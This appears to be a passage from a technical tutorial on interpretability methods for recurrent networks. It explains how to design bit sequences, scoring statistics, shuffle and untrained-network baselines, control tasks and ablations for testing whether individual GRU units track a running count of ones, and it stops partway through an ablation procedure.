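| Running count | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| A | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.100 | 0.190 | 0.271 | 0.344 |
| B | 0.100 | 0.190 | 0.271 | 0.344 | 0.410 | 0.469 | 0.522 | 0.570 |
| C | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.100 | 0.190 | 0.271 | 0.344 |

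B rises during the four zeros, which shows that it does not track only the count. C has exactly the same trace as A, so this sequence alone cannot distinguish them. In the first sequence, C falls after each zero while the count stays the same, which hints at what C tracks. But a unit that combined the count with the position could also fall there, for example by tracking the number of ones minus a quarter of the number of zeros.

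The final values of the two sequences rule this out. Both have a count of four at step 8, yet C is at 0.262 in one and 0.344 in the other, so its value must depend on something besides the count and the position. The differing last bit could be the reason. But C finishes at 0.226 in 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0, which also has four ones and ends in a zero like the first sequence, so the order of the earlier bits matters too. A unit that depended only on the count would finish at the same value in all three sequences, as A does at 0.344.

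### Heatmaps and interactive viewers

For a GRU with a few dozen units, a heatmap with one row per unit and one column per step is often enough to pick out units that may be counting. A unit that counts ones changes colour only at the ones, while one that counts steps changes colour at every bit. Researchers built interactive viewers to handle larger networks and text inputs. An early one, LSTMVis, plots selected units as lines and finds other inputs with similar hidden states. Such plots become hard to read with hundreds of units.

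Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, took a different approach in a viewer called RNNVis. They measured how much each unit changes, on average, when the network reads a given word, and then grouped units and words by these responses. A bit stream has only two inputs, so the measure reduces to two numbers per unit. For the first sequence above, they are:

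| Unit | Average change after a 1 | Average change after a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.086 | 0 |
| B | +0.077 | +0.066 |
| C | +0.088 | −0.022 |

These averages distinguish the three units more clearly than the correlations did. But, as Ming and colleagues acknowledge, averaging removes information about how a response depends on the previous state. For example, the averages do not show that A's steps shrink from 0.1 to 0.073, and a unit tracking ones minus a quarter of the zeros could have almost the same averages as C.

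*DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) groups similar hidden states of the whole network into a diagram, with arrows for the transitions between groups. It needs only recorded hidden states, so the loop above would supply its input. For a network that counts, the diagram should look like a chain that moves forward at each 1 and stays in place at each 0, although high counts may fall into one group if their states are close together. In a 28-person study on GRUs trained on text, programmers using DeepSeer identified the causes of wrong predictions more accurately than programmers using LIME, which explains individual predictions without looking inside the network. Wang and colleagues did not compare the diagram with a plain plot of hidden states, which may work just as well for a small GRU reading bits.

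## Choosing bit sequences that separate the count from related variables

In the three-unit example, one of the sequences could not distinguish the counter from the fading memory. To find a counting unit, the experimenter needs sequences on which the count and related variables take different values. Random bits separate them poorly, because both the position and a fading memory of recent bits follow the count closely.

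### Why random bits mislead

Suppose an experimenter records many sequences of 20 fair bits and pools the hidden states from all steps. The position t takes each value from 1 to 20 equally often, so its mean is 10.5 and its variance is (20² − 1)/12 = 33.25. At step t, the count n has mean t/2 and variance t/4. Its variance over the whole pool is the variance of those means plus the average variance around them. Only the means contribute to its covariance with t:

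```
Var(n)      = 33.25/4 + 10.5/4 = 10.94
Cov(n, t)   = 33.25/2 = 16.63
correlation = 16.63 / √(10.94 × 33.25) = 0.87
```

A unit that rises by the same amount at every step and ignores the bits has a correlation of about 0.87 with the count. Over 100 steps, the correlation is 0.97. Collecting more sequences doesn't lower it, because it comes from how the experimenter draws the bits.

Using only the states at step 20 removes the clock, which has the same value in every sequence there. It doesn't remove the fading memory. A unit that loses 10% of its value at each step holds, up to a constant factor, the sum m of the bits weighted by 0.9^k, where k is the number of steps since the bit arrived. Fair bits are independent and each has variance 1/4, so with k running from 0 to 19:

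```
Cov(m, n)   = (1/4) Σ 0.9^k  = 8.784/4
Var(m)      = (1/4) Σ 0.81^k = 5.185/4
Var(n)      = 20/4
correlation = 8.784 / √(5.185 × 20) = 0.86
```

Clock-like activity occurs in some recurrent networks. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019), the main component of activity across 128 LSTM memory cells rose steadily while the agent timed an interval. In *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025), Lu, Zhang and colleagues trained a recurrent network with linear state updates to pick the longest of three stimuli, and the activity of 61.8% of its units rose or fell steadily during the delays between stimuli. Both tasks involve timing, which favours clock-like activity, but Lu and colleagues saw such ramps even before training when they used a structured initialisation.

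Trained probes are also vulnerable to correlations between the count and related variables. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), strengthening the correlation between a feature that the network's representation lacked and one that it contained raised a probe's accuracy for the missing feature. Before recording unit activity, the experimenter can therefore check how well the position and the last few bits alone predict the count in a proposed set of sequences.

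### Pairs that separate the variables

For each related variable, the table gives two sequences that have the same count but different values of that variable, or the reverse. The fading memory is the one from the three-unit example, and the last row assumes a network that outputs whether most bits so far are ones.

| Related variable | First sequence | Second sequence | Its value | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
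| Position | 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 | 3, then 5 | 2 in both |
| Ones minus zeros | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 1 0 | 1 in both | 2, then 3 |
| Proportion of ones | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 1 1 0 | 2/3 in both | 2, then 4 |
| Recent bits (fading memory) | 1 1 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 | 0.225, then 0.271 | 3 in both |
| Last bit | 1 1 0 | 1 0 1 | 0, then 1 | 2 in both |
| Parity | 0 0 1 | 1 1 1 | odd in both | 1, then 3 |
| Upcoming output | 1 1 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 0 | "yes" in both | 3, then 4 |

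A single pair of sequences rarely isolates one variable. The difference between ones and zeros equals 2n − t, where n is the count and t is the position, so fixing any two of count, position and difference also fixes the third. In the first row, the difference changes along with the position.

The most likely alternative to the count depends on the task the network learned. *State-Reification Networks* (2019) describes tanh networks trained to report whether a binary sequence of fixed length contains more ones than zeros. Such a network could track either the number of ones or the difference between the numbers of ones and zeros, and the two are perfectly correlated across sequences at the last step.

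The count is hardest to separate from the upcoming output when the network reports the count at every step. A correct output equals the count, so only errors can distinguish a unit that holds the count from one that holds the upcoming output. A network that reports only after a final cue partly avoids this problem. If the network predicts the next bit, as Xu's does, the experimenter should also supply every bit. When such a network generates freely, each bit it samples becomes its next input, so the experimenter no longer controls the sequence.

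Inserting or deleting zeros separates the count from most of the variables in the table. These edits can turn any sequence into any other with the same number of ones, since moving a zero is the same as deleting it in one place and inserting it in another. If inserting a zero anywhere never changes a unit's value, that value can depend only on the count. The unit could still encode only the count's parity, or whether the count has passed some threshold, and ruling those out requires sequences with different counts.

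### Ways to build the set

Recording the GRU's states for every possible sequence is easy at ten bits and still practical at 20. For a 64-unit GRU, the roughly 2.1 million states take about half a gigabyte in single precision. The complete set has no sampling error and contains every pair of sequences that separates the count from a related variable. But it includes each sequence once, so the correlations at any given step are the same as for fair random bits, and the experimenter still has to select or reweight states to remove them.

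The simplest selection is to compare all sequences at the same step. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) uses the same tactic on language, with control datasets in which every example has the same tense, or a subject or object of the same grammatical number. It trains networks on these datasets so that their task doesn't require the property, and then probes for it anyway. With bits, fixing the step prevents the step number from varying with the count, but it makes the count, the difference between ones and zeros, and the proportion of ones interchangeable, because at step 20, for example, each determines the other two.

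Comparing several fixed steps separates the count of ones from the difference between ones and zeros and from the proportion of ones. After eight ones, the difference is 4 at step 12 and −4 at step 20, while the proportion falls from 0.67 to 0.40. A unit that tracks the count therefore has the same tuning curve against the count at both steps, while the curve of a unit that tracks the difference or the proportion changes.

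If the experimenter draws a new probability of a one for each sequence, uniformly between 0 and 1, every count from 0 to t is equally likely at step t. This lowers the clock's correlation with the count, pooled over steps 1 to 20, from 0.87 to 0.61. However, the fading memory's correlation with the count at step 20 rises from 0.86 to 0.98, because a sequence with many ones overall now tends to have many recent ones too.

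Reordering the same bits helps distinguish a counter from the fading-memory unit. The position, count, difference, proportion and parity stay constant, so a counter's final value should not change. With ten ones in twenty bits, the fading-memory unit ends at 0.227 if the ones all come first and at 0.651 if they all come last. Those are its average values for about five and fifteen ones, so the effect of order is easy to see despite the correlation of 0.98.

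An experimenter can also summarise the effect of order by regressing a unit's value at step 20 on the 20 bits. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, used this kind of regression, called an integration kernel, on language models that saw one letter at a time and had to say which of two letters was more frequent. A correct count gives every position the same weight. On average across the seven models, the weights were much larger for the last letters when the models answered directly, and nearly equal across positions when the models reasoned first.

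With fair bits, a counter in a GRU, even a saturating one, would also give equal weights, because swapping two bits never changes its value. For the fading memory, each weight is 10% smaller than the one after it. A last-bit unit has a single nonzero weight, and clocks and parity units have none. The difference also gives equal weights, so equal weights don't distinguish it from the count. Xue and colleagues applied the method to the models' answers and did not test whether the models' hidden states carried a running count.

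### Inserting zeros and other filler

Inserting zeros changes the position without changing the count. The closest published precedent is from Grant and colleagues, whose networks had to reproduce a number of items. For some of their transformers, they gave each token in the first part of the sequence a 20% chance of being a filler that the network should ignore, so position no longer determined the count.

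Grant and colleagues then tested whether the transformers summed a contribution from every token by swapping internal values between runs and checking whether the output changed as it would under a summing algorithm. It did in 93.5% of tests on transformers trained with filler and 80.0% on those trained without it. They took the lower figure to mean that the second group relied partly on position. Filler during training therefore affected what the networks learned, whereas adding zeros after training only helps the experimenter tell the variables apart. They trained their GRUs without filler, so the count and the position rose together in the first part of each sequence.

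A bracket-counting task in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) already included filler, with noise making up half the characters in each 175-step stream. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) probed six language models with sequences that mixed target items with other items, varying the number of target items separately from the total length. Separate linear readouts recovered count and length along nearly perpendicular directions. A readout fitted on sequences containing only the target item, where count and length are equal, failed on the mixed sequences. It could score well on the target-only sequences without isolating the count.

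Zeros can serve as filler because they leave the count unchanged, but each zero subtracts one from the total for a unit that tracks ones minus zeros. A neutral third symbol would change neither variable, but a network trained only on bits has not learned how to respond to one. Long runs of zeros can also be rare in training. If the training bits are fair, any given stretch of ten has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being all zeros, so a unit that drifts during such a run may still track the count well on ordinary sequences.

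### Coverage at the extremes

Sequences of fair random bits mostly produce counts near the middle of the range. Among 10,000 random sequences of 20 bits, about 1,760 contain ten ones, but only about two contain eighteen. If the unit's values vary about equally at both counts, the average at eighteen has a standard error roughly 31 times as large as the average at ten. A tuning curve from such data is therefore imprecise at its ends, where a saturating counter would flatten most.

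Drawing the probability uniformly gives about 476 sequences for every count. Choosing the count first and then shuffling the ones into random places produces the same distribution and lets the experimenter set the number of sequences per count exactly. With either method, reordering can reveal little or nothing at the top of the range, because only one 20-bit sequence has twenty ones and only twenty have nineteen.

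Pooling over steps adds a bias towards small counts, because every sequence that reaches a high count passes through the lower ones first. Grant and colleagues note the same imbalance in their data. They drew totals uniformly from 1 to 20, so every sequence passed through a count of 1 but only a twentieth reached 20. They suggest this may partly explain why their interventions worked less well on large counts, but they did not test it.

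A set of sequences for a GRU trained on 20 bits could cover steps 8, 12, 16 and 20, with up to 50 different bit orders for every possible count at each step, for a total of at most 3,000 sequences. A unit's activation depends on bit order if it varies among sequences with the same step and count, and on position if it shifts between steps at the same count.

Even with balanced probe sequences, unbalanced training can affect the results. If a unit's curve flattens above sixteen ones, the unit may be saturating, or the network may have seen too few such sequences in training to learn how to handle them. *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (2026) describes a related gap in training networks to combine the parts of a binary string. Some combinations were missing from short training strings and appeared only when the strings reached 62 to 100 bits or more. Training a second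 GRU on sequences with varied probabilities of ones would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Held-out counts and longer sequences

Holding out some sequences when fitting a probe is a weaker test than it looks, because many sequences share their early states. At step 3 there are only eight possible states, so a random split will put copies of the same state in both the fitting and test data. Holding out every sequence with a given count is stricter. Dai and Fan did this because their models' states had more dimensions than there were counts to fit, so an unconstrained readout could fit every point perfectly. For a single unit, this test fits a smooth curve to the unit's values at the other counts and checks whether the curve predicts its value at the missing one.

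Leaving some counts out of training separately tests whether the network itself generalises. Grant and colleagues excluded totals of 4, 9, 14 and 17, which spread the gaps over the range, included odd, even and prime numbers, and left three trained totals at each end. A sequence with twenty items still passes through a count of four, but the network had never seen a sequence that stopped there. A GRU that reports the count at every step would still be trained on the missing number unless the experimenter also removed that step from the training loss.

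Sequence lengths need to vary too. Dräger (2026, *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*) trained tanh networks to repeat an eight-symbol sequence two, three or four times. He acknowledges that the hidden states can be described equally well as tracking the position within the current copy and the number of copies left, or as counting down the steps left. With eight symbols, 13 steps left always means two copies left and three symbols already produced. If some sequences had five symbols, 13 steps left could also mean three copies left and two symbols produced, and the two descriptions would predict different states.

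Probing within the training length shows what a unit tracks on the inputs the network learned from. Probing on longer sequences shows how far the mechanism extends, though a unit that fails there may still have counted correctly within its range. In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (2022), LSTMs reading 1,000-step bracket sequences mostly failed shortly before the end, where the depth should return to zero. According to the paper, they failed because they subtracted slightly more for each closing bracket than they added for each opening one. An error that small could easily go unnoticed in short sequences.

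In *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), by contrast, supervised GRUs stayed perfectly accurate on sequences four times as long as those in training, on tasks such as parity. Those tasks have a fixed number of states, so a longer sequence revisits states the network has already learned, whereas a running count keeps reaching new values. Dai and Fan applied their readouts beyond the length up to which each model usually counted correctly. In the earliest layer they probed, the readout still rose with the true count, at 0.3 to 0.5 of its former rate in five models and 0.06 in the sixth. In the last layer, the readout fell as the true count rose in all six models.

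Test sequences can vary length and count separately. A sequence of forty bits with ten ones is longer than the training sequences but has a familiar count. A sequence of twenty ones has a familiar length but an unfamiliar count, if ones and zeros were equally likely in training. A unit that fails only on the long sequences probably loses some of its value during zeros or depends on position. One that fails only on the sequences with high counts has more likely reached the limit of its range.

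## Scoring each unit and ruling out chance

Recording every unit on a balanced set of sequences produces one trace per unit per sequence, often thousands in all. Researchers first searched such traces by eye. Numerical scores make the search systematic, but when there are many units, some will score well by chance, and units can also score well in a network that has learned nothing.

### Finding units by eye

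In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained LSTMs, GRUs and tanh networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux kernel's source code. They coloured the text according to the value of one LSTM memory cell at a time. One cell's value started high on each line and decayed with every character until the next newline, so it tracked position in the line. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or grew stronger with deeper indentation. The quotation cell worked over about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back through only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggested that such cells develop on shorter passages and then generalise.

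These cells show that training can produce units a person can interpret, but they are hand-picked examples from LSTMs, with no score for each cell and no comparison with an untrained network. For GRUs, the paper reports only how often the gates were close to 0 or 1. In the first layer, update gates were rarely below 0.1, so those units seldom held their old values. A unit that counts ones must hold its value whenever the bit is 0, so in a GRU that reads bits, it is quick to check whether the unit's update gate is nearly closed on those steps.

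In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained 20 GRUs with 15 units each to compute the value of nested sums such as (5 − (2 + 3)), read one symbol at a time. They then plotted the best network's units on three expressions. Units 1 and 12 changed sharply whenever the network had to switch from adding to subtracting. Unit 10 might have marked the scope of a minus sign. The last unit responded to minus signs but seemed to have other functions too. Hupkes and colleagues found it hard to draw definite conclusions from such plots, which also don't show anything spread over several units.

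Hupkes and colleagues tested two guesses about how the network computes its answer. It could keep a running total, adding or subtracting each number as it arrives, or work out each bracket separately and combine the results later. Partway through (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), just after the 3, the running total is 6 and the value inside the current bracket is −1. They fitted linear models, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict each quantity from all 15 units. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the running total and 0.52 with the bracket-by-bracket result. A classifier that predicted whether the network was adding or subtracting was right 98% to 100% of the time on expressions with up to five numbers, and 93% of the time with nine.

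Even with a correlation of 0.95, the predicted running total changed at every symbol, while the true total often stays constant for several symbols. Similarly, a unit that drifts during zeros could still correlate highly with the count.

### Five scores

Let h be a unit's value, n the count and t the position. Five scores are useful for comparing units:

- Correlation at a fixed step compares h with n across sequences of the same length. It measures how well a straight line fits.
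- Partial correlation given position uses all steps. It removes the best straight-line fit on t from both h and n, and correlates what remains.
- Variance explained by the tuning curve is the share of the variance of h that disappears when the count is held fixed. It reaches 1 if h depends only on the count.
- Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing h reduces the uncertainty about n.
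- Exact-count accuracy is how often a decoder that receives only h gives the right count.

Three ordinary correlations are enough to compute the partial correlation:

```
r(h,n | t) = (r_hn − r_ht · r_nt) / √((1 − r_ht²)(1 − r_nt²))
```

With fair bits, the average count at step t is t/2. Subtracting this line leaves a remainder that averages zero at every step, so a unit that tracks only position has a partial correlation of zero with the count, even if its activation follows a curve. This no longer holds if ones become more common later in the sequence, because the average count then curves with position. The correction also doesn't rule out units that keep a fading memory of recent bits.

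*Analyzing analytical methods* (Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi, 2020) uses a similar score that controls for several related variables at once. The score is how much the squared error falls when the network's activity is added to a regression on the controlled variables. With one unit and one controlled variable, it equals the square of the partial correlation. For bits, the controlled variables could include the position and the last few bits.

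The table compares the other four scores for idealised units without noise. Each unit has read 20 bits, and all counts from 0 to 20 are equally common. The hill-shaped unit peaks at a count of ten and falls equally on both sides. The "only at ten" unit has one value at a count of ten and another at every other count, like the units in Korsky and Berwick's automaton. All scores are for a single step, where partial and ordinary correlation are the same.

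| Unit | Correlation | Variance explained | Mutual information (bits) | Exact-count accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating counter, gate 0.1 | 0.96 | 1 | 4.39 | 100% |
| Saturating counter, gate 0.5 | 0.61 | 1 | 4.39 | 100% |
| Hill-shaped | 0 | 1 | 3.44 | 52% |
| Only at ten | 0 | 1 | 0.28 | 9.5% |
| Parity | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 9.5% |
| Last bit | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 9.5% |

Correlation cannot distinguish the faster saturating counter, whose value identifies every count, from a unit that holds only the last bit. Rank correlation, which compares orderings, would give that counter a perfect score but would still give the hill-shaped unit zero. A search based on either measure would discard the hill-shaped unit, even though its value narrows the count to at most two possibilities.

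Variance explained has the opposite weakness, since it is 1 for the parity unit even though a decoder reading that unit gets the count right only 9.5% of the time. High variance explained with low exact-count accuracy therefore suggests that a unit tracks parity or a threshold, or is tuned to one count.

Mutual information and accuracy depend on how finely the decoder can distinguish values of h. If the experimenter rounds every value to two decimal places, the counter with a gate of 0.1 stays perfectly accurate, but the one with a gate of 0.5 falls to 43% because all counts from eight upwards round to 1.00. An answer that is off by one also lowers accuracy as much as one that is off by ten, so it is useful to report the average size of the error too.

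### The best of many units

Suppose a network has 128 units whose values are pure noise, and the experimenter computes each unit's correlation with the count over 100 independent sequences. Each correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.1. The median of the largest absolute value follows from the normal distribution:

```
standard deviation of r    = 1 / √99 ≈ 0.10
P(|Z| < z)^128 = 1/2       gives z ≈ 2.78
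median of the largest |r|  ≈ 2.78 × 0.10 ≈ 0.28
```

By chance alone, about six of the 128 units would pass the usual test for significance at the 5% level. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates this problem using BERT, a language model, with randomly set weights. Some components of its activity on 300 film-review sentences had nominally significant correlations with whether the review was positive. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people.

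The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of units. For 128 units, the absolute correlation has to exceed about 0.35 with 100 sequences, or 0.11 with 1,000. If the experimenter also tries several scores and task variables, those count as additional tests.

Shuffling gives a threshold for any score. The experimenter randomly reassigns the counts to the sequences, rescores every unit and records the highest score. After 1,000 repetitions, the threshold for the highest unshuffled score is the value that only 5% of the recorded scores exceed. This method accounts for similarity between units, which makes the Bonferroni threshold stricter than necessary.

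Two of the scores need this correction even for a single unit. With five sequences for each of 21 counts, the tuning curve of a noise unit explains 19% of the variance on average, because each count's average partly fits the noise. If the experimenter sorts h into ten equally filled bins, the same noise unit has an estimated mutual information of about 1.3 bits, more than the parity unit in the table. With 100 sequences per count, this bias falls to about 0.06 bits. Fitting the tuning curve on some sequences and measuring the variance explained on others also removes the advantage it gets from fitting noise. Because the highest of 128 scores is usually partly due to luck, the experimenter should choose the best unit on one set of sequences and report its score on another.

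The shuffle has to move whole sequences. Suppose a noise unit takes a random value at the start of each sequence and keeps it for all 20 steps. Over 100 sequences, its 2,000 states contain only 100 independent values. Its partial correlation with the count, controlling for position, has a standard deviation of about 0.083, nearly four times the 0.022 expected from 2,000 independent states. Shuffling individual states would give a standard deviation near 0.022 and make many noise units look significant.

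Shuffling individual states also makes a clock look like a counter. On fair random sequences, shuffling the states reduces the clock's correlation with the count from 0.87 to almost zero. Pairing each sequence with the whole series of counts from another sequence leaves the correlation at 0.87, because every series rises with position. This second comparison correctly shows that the clock's score does not depend on which bits it read.

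### An untrained GRU as a baseline

Shuffling rules out chance, but not the possibility that a GRU follows the count without having learned anything. In a new GRU with small random weights, the sums that feed the gates are close to zero, so the gates are close to σ(0) = 0.5. If the recurrent weights are negligible and the candidate is small enough for tanh to have little effect, a unit with input weight w and bias b follows:

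```
h_t = 0.5 · h_(t−1) + 0.5 · (w·x_t + b)
    = constant + w · (x_t/2 + x_(t−1)/4 + x_(t−2)/8 + ...)
```

The constant depends only on the step. The rest is a fading memory that halves at each step. Its weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on sum to about 2, and their squares to about 1.333. For fair bits at step 20, the calculation used earlier for the slower fading memory then gives:

```
correlation = 2 / √(1.333 × 20) ≈ 0.39
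```

The sign of the correlation depends on w, but its size does not, so almost every unit has about the same absolute correlation. With 100 sequences, a typical unit would pass the corrected threshold of 0.35. Recurrent weights change the correlation somewhat. A unit with almost no input weight receives each bit through other units, one step late, and its correlation is about 0.52.

How the experimenter draws the bits matters even more. If each sequence has its own uniformly drawn probability of a one, the absolute correlation at step 20 rises from 0.39 to 0.81. A correlation of 0.8 on such data is therefore no evidence that training produced a counter.

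Javed, White and Sutton (2021), in *Scalable Online Recurrent Learning Using Columnar Neural Networks*, measured this fading in untrained GRUs and LSTMs with PyTorch's default weights. They set the internal state to ones and fed in zeros for 20 steps. Without bias terms, the state was close to zero within five steps. This is expected, because gates near 0.5 leave about 3% of the starting value after five steps. With bias terms, the state settled at a nonzero constant. Other initialization methods can produce longer memories, so the baseline should be initialized the same way as the trained network.

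Untrained networks have done well in published probing studies too. Chrupała and colleagues examined speech models with four GRU layers of 2,048 units each. They trained a linear classifier to identify the phoneme (speech sound) being spoken from the state at a single step. Its scores on trained and untrained GRU models were close at every layer. When they averaged the states over the whole utterance, the scores clearly differed, because the untrained network's activity averaged out to about zero. They recommend always running the analysis on an untrained model as well. Averaging is less useful for a running count, because it removes the step-by-step values.

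The size of the gap depends on the property. In *Revisiting Topic-Guided Language Models* (2023), a probe identified a text's main topic from an LSTM's state for 18% to 51% of test sequences, depending on the dataset, a 15% to 30% improvement over an untrained LSTM. *No Training Required* (2019) tested random sentence encoders on tasks such as predicting a sentence's length. On many tasks, the recurrent encoders did much better than a random method without recurrence, and the paper concludes that they capture word order.

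Research on image networks shows how easily a unit can be mistaken for a counter. Nasr and colleagues had reported that 9.6% of the 37,632 units in one layer of an object-recognition network responded selectively to the number of dots in an image. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, applied the same test to an untrained copy of the network and found that 12.8% of the units passed. The original test used only seven images for each combination of number and visual style. With 20 images per combination, the share in the trained network fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero.

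Zhang and Wu blame the small sample, but this is probably only part of the explanation. The test required a significant effect of number at the 1% level, so only about 1% of units with purely random responses should have passed. The untrained units may have responded to image features that vary with number. The test also required no significant effect of visual style, so units could have dropped out because larger samples make small style effects easier to detect. In a network that Zhang and Wu trained to recognise numbers, about 60% of units still passed with 100 images per combination.

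The false units even had convincing tuning curves. Zhang and Wu grouped units by the number that produced their strongest response and averaged the curves within each group, as the earlier study had done. Even in the untrained network, each group's average curve peaked at its number, much like recordings from monkey neurons. Averaging noise curves grouped by their highest point also produces a peak, so the experimenter should choose each unit's preferred count on one set of sequences and draw its curve from another.

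### Control tasks

A flexible enough decoder can also recover the count from an untrained unit. In the simplified unit above, with w = 1 and no bias, the sequence 1 1 0 ends at 0/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375. In binary this is 0.011, which contains the three bits in reverse order. Every sequence of a given length ends at a different value, so a lookup table with one entry per value could do the counting itself and be right every time, provided the arithmetic was precise enough.

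Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a test for memorisation by probes. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the states of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. They also trained the same probes on a control task in which each word in the vocabulary had a random label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Low selectivity suggests that the probe could have memorised the answers.

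| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The more flexible probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task but over 20 on the random one. Selectivity also helped distinguish trained from untrained networks. A linear probe scored 96.3% on an untrained bidirectional LSTM that received ELMo's word vectors, and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. But the probe's selectivity was 20.6 points on the untrained network and 31.4 on the trained one, probably because the untrained states made it easier to identify each word.

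Later work criticised how these tasks are constructed. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same label in the control task, so a model that only memorises does best on that task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the probe must learn the random labels by itself. Its method scored 74.48% on random labels, which would have made it look like the least selective probe, but this conflicted with the paper's other tests. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring probes by how compactly they allow the labels to be encoded, and argues that this avoids the tuning that selectivity requires. The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents control tasks as a baseline for probe accuracy.

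The objection in *Probing via Prompting* matters for counting units. Suppose the experimenter gives each count a random label, so that seven becomes "twelve" and eight becomes "three". If the unit counts perfectly, a decoder that learns one label per count will do equally well with the real and random labels. The decoder's selectivity would then be zero even though the unit holds the count.

The random labels should therefore depend on something other than the count. For instance, each of the eight patterns of the last three bits could have its own random label. A decoder reading a good counter should then do poorly, while one reading an untrained unit could do well. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes two controls for position. Its probes predict whether copying a language model's hidden state into another run will succeed,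 which happens more often for states early in a chain of reasoning. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on did better than the second control, so they used more than position.

A simple decoder for a single unit can also limit memorisation. It can store the unit's average value for each count, then choose the count whose average is closest to the unit's current value. For 20-bit sequences, this decoder fits only 21 numbers, one for each count from 0 to 20, which is far too few to memorise thousands of sequences.

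### Several training runs

GRUs trained from different random seeds can differ as much as those of Fun and colleagues, so the experimenter should repeat the whole search on several networks. Because unit 17 in one network does not correspond to unit 17 in another, the experimenter should compare each network's best score, or the number of units above a threshold.

The experimenter can save each seed's weights before and after training, then compare the two versions of the network to see how much training changed its best score. Using separate sets of seeds for trained and untrained networks also works. If five trained GRUs all have higher best scores than five untrained ones, the probability of that happening if training made no difference is 1 in 252. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests comparing with partially trained networks, which for a GRU could show whether a counting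 unit appears as the network learns its task.

The trained and untrained networks should have the same number of units and read the same sequences, and the experimenter should choose the best unit from each in the same way. Each network then has the same number of chances to score high by luck, so the comparison accounts for both the selection of the best unit and how well an untrained GRU already tracks the count.

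## Testing whether the network uses the unit

A unit that scores better than the shuffled-data and untrained-network controls carries information about the count, but the network might not use that information. To find out, an experimenter has to change the unit's value and see whether the output changes.

Neuroscientists face the same problem. *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question* (Jones and Kording, 2019) describes four kinds of evidence that neurons carry the influence of a stimulus on behaviour: their activity relates to both the stimulus and the behaviour, inactivating them stops the behaviour, activating them produces it, and parallel pathways do not show the same activity. A tuning curve provides only part of the first kind. Neuroscientists also record only a tiny share of neurons, so unrecorded ones could explain a correlation. In a GRU, the experimenter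 can record every unit, but all the units respond to the same bits. If two units always change together, recordings alone cannot show which one affects the output.

### When scores and use disagree

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested whether the neurons that score best are also the ones a model uses. They studied multilingual BERT, a transformer with 768 neurons in each layer's representation of a word, and ranked the neurons in three ways by relevance to grammatical attributes such as tense. The first ranking used the weights of a linear probe. The second added neurons one at a time, choosing whichever most improved a probe that assumes normally distributed values. The third used no probe and ranked neurons by how much their average value differed between values of an attribute, such as past and present tense.

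When Antverg and Belinkov trained probes on only a few top-ranked neurons, the second ranking worked best. Even the linear probe did better with the second ranking than with the linear probe's own. They then shifted the top-ranked neurons towards their average values for a different tense or gender, and counted how often the model predicted the same word in a different form, such as "made" instead of "makes". In this test, the second ranking usually did worst. For English tense in layer 2, shifting the top 150 neurons from the second ranking produced the intended change in 26% of predictions, while shifting only 30 from the third ranking produced it in 38%.

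Part of the third ranking's advantage may come from larger edits. Each neuron was shifted in proportion to the difference between its averages, and this ranking puts the neurons with the largest differences first. This does not explain why the linear ranking also usually beat the second one.

The type of edit also mattered a lot. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons from the third ranking caused errors in 49% of predictions and made the intended change in 37% of all predictions. Setting the same neurons to zero caused errors in 1% and made the intended change in none. In most cases, about 400 neurons in that layer could be set to zero without affecting the output. A unit may therefore matter to a network even if setting it to zero changes nothing. However, the shifts were up to eight times the difference between averages, far more than the model would normally produce. In a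 GRU, a shift that large could push a unit outside its range of −1 to 1.

### Ablation

Ablation replaces a unit's value with one that should carry no information about the current sequence. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) distinguishes four replacements: zero, the average over many inputs, random noise, and a value from another input. For a GRU that counts ones, the procedure is:

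1. Measure the network's accuracy at each count without any edit.
2. Run each sequence to a chosen step and replace the unit's value, leaving the other units alone.
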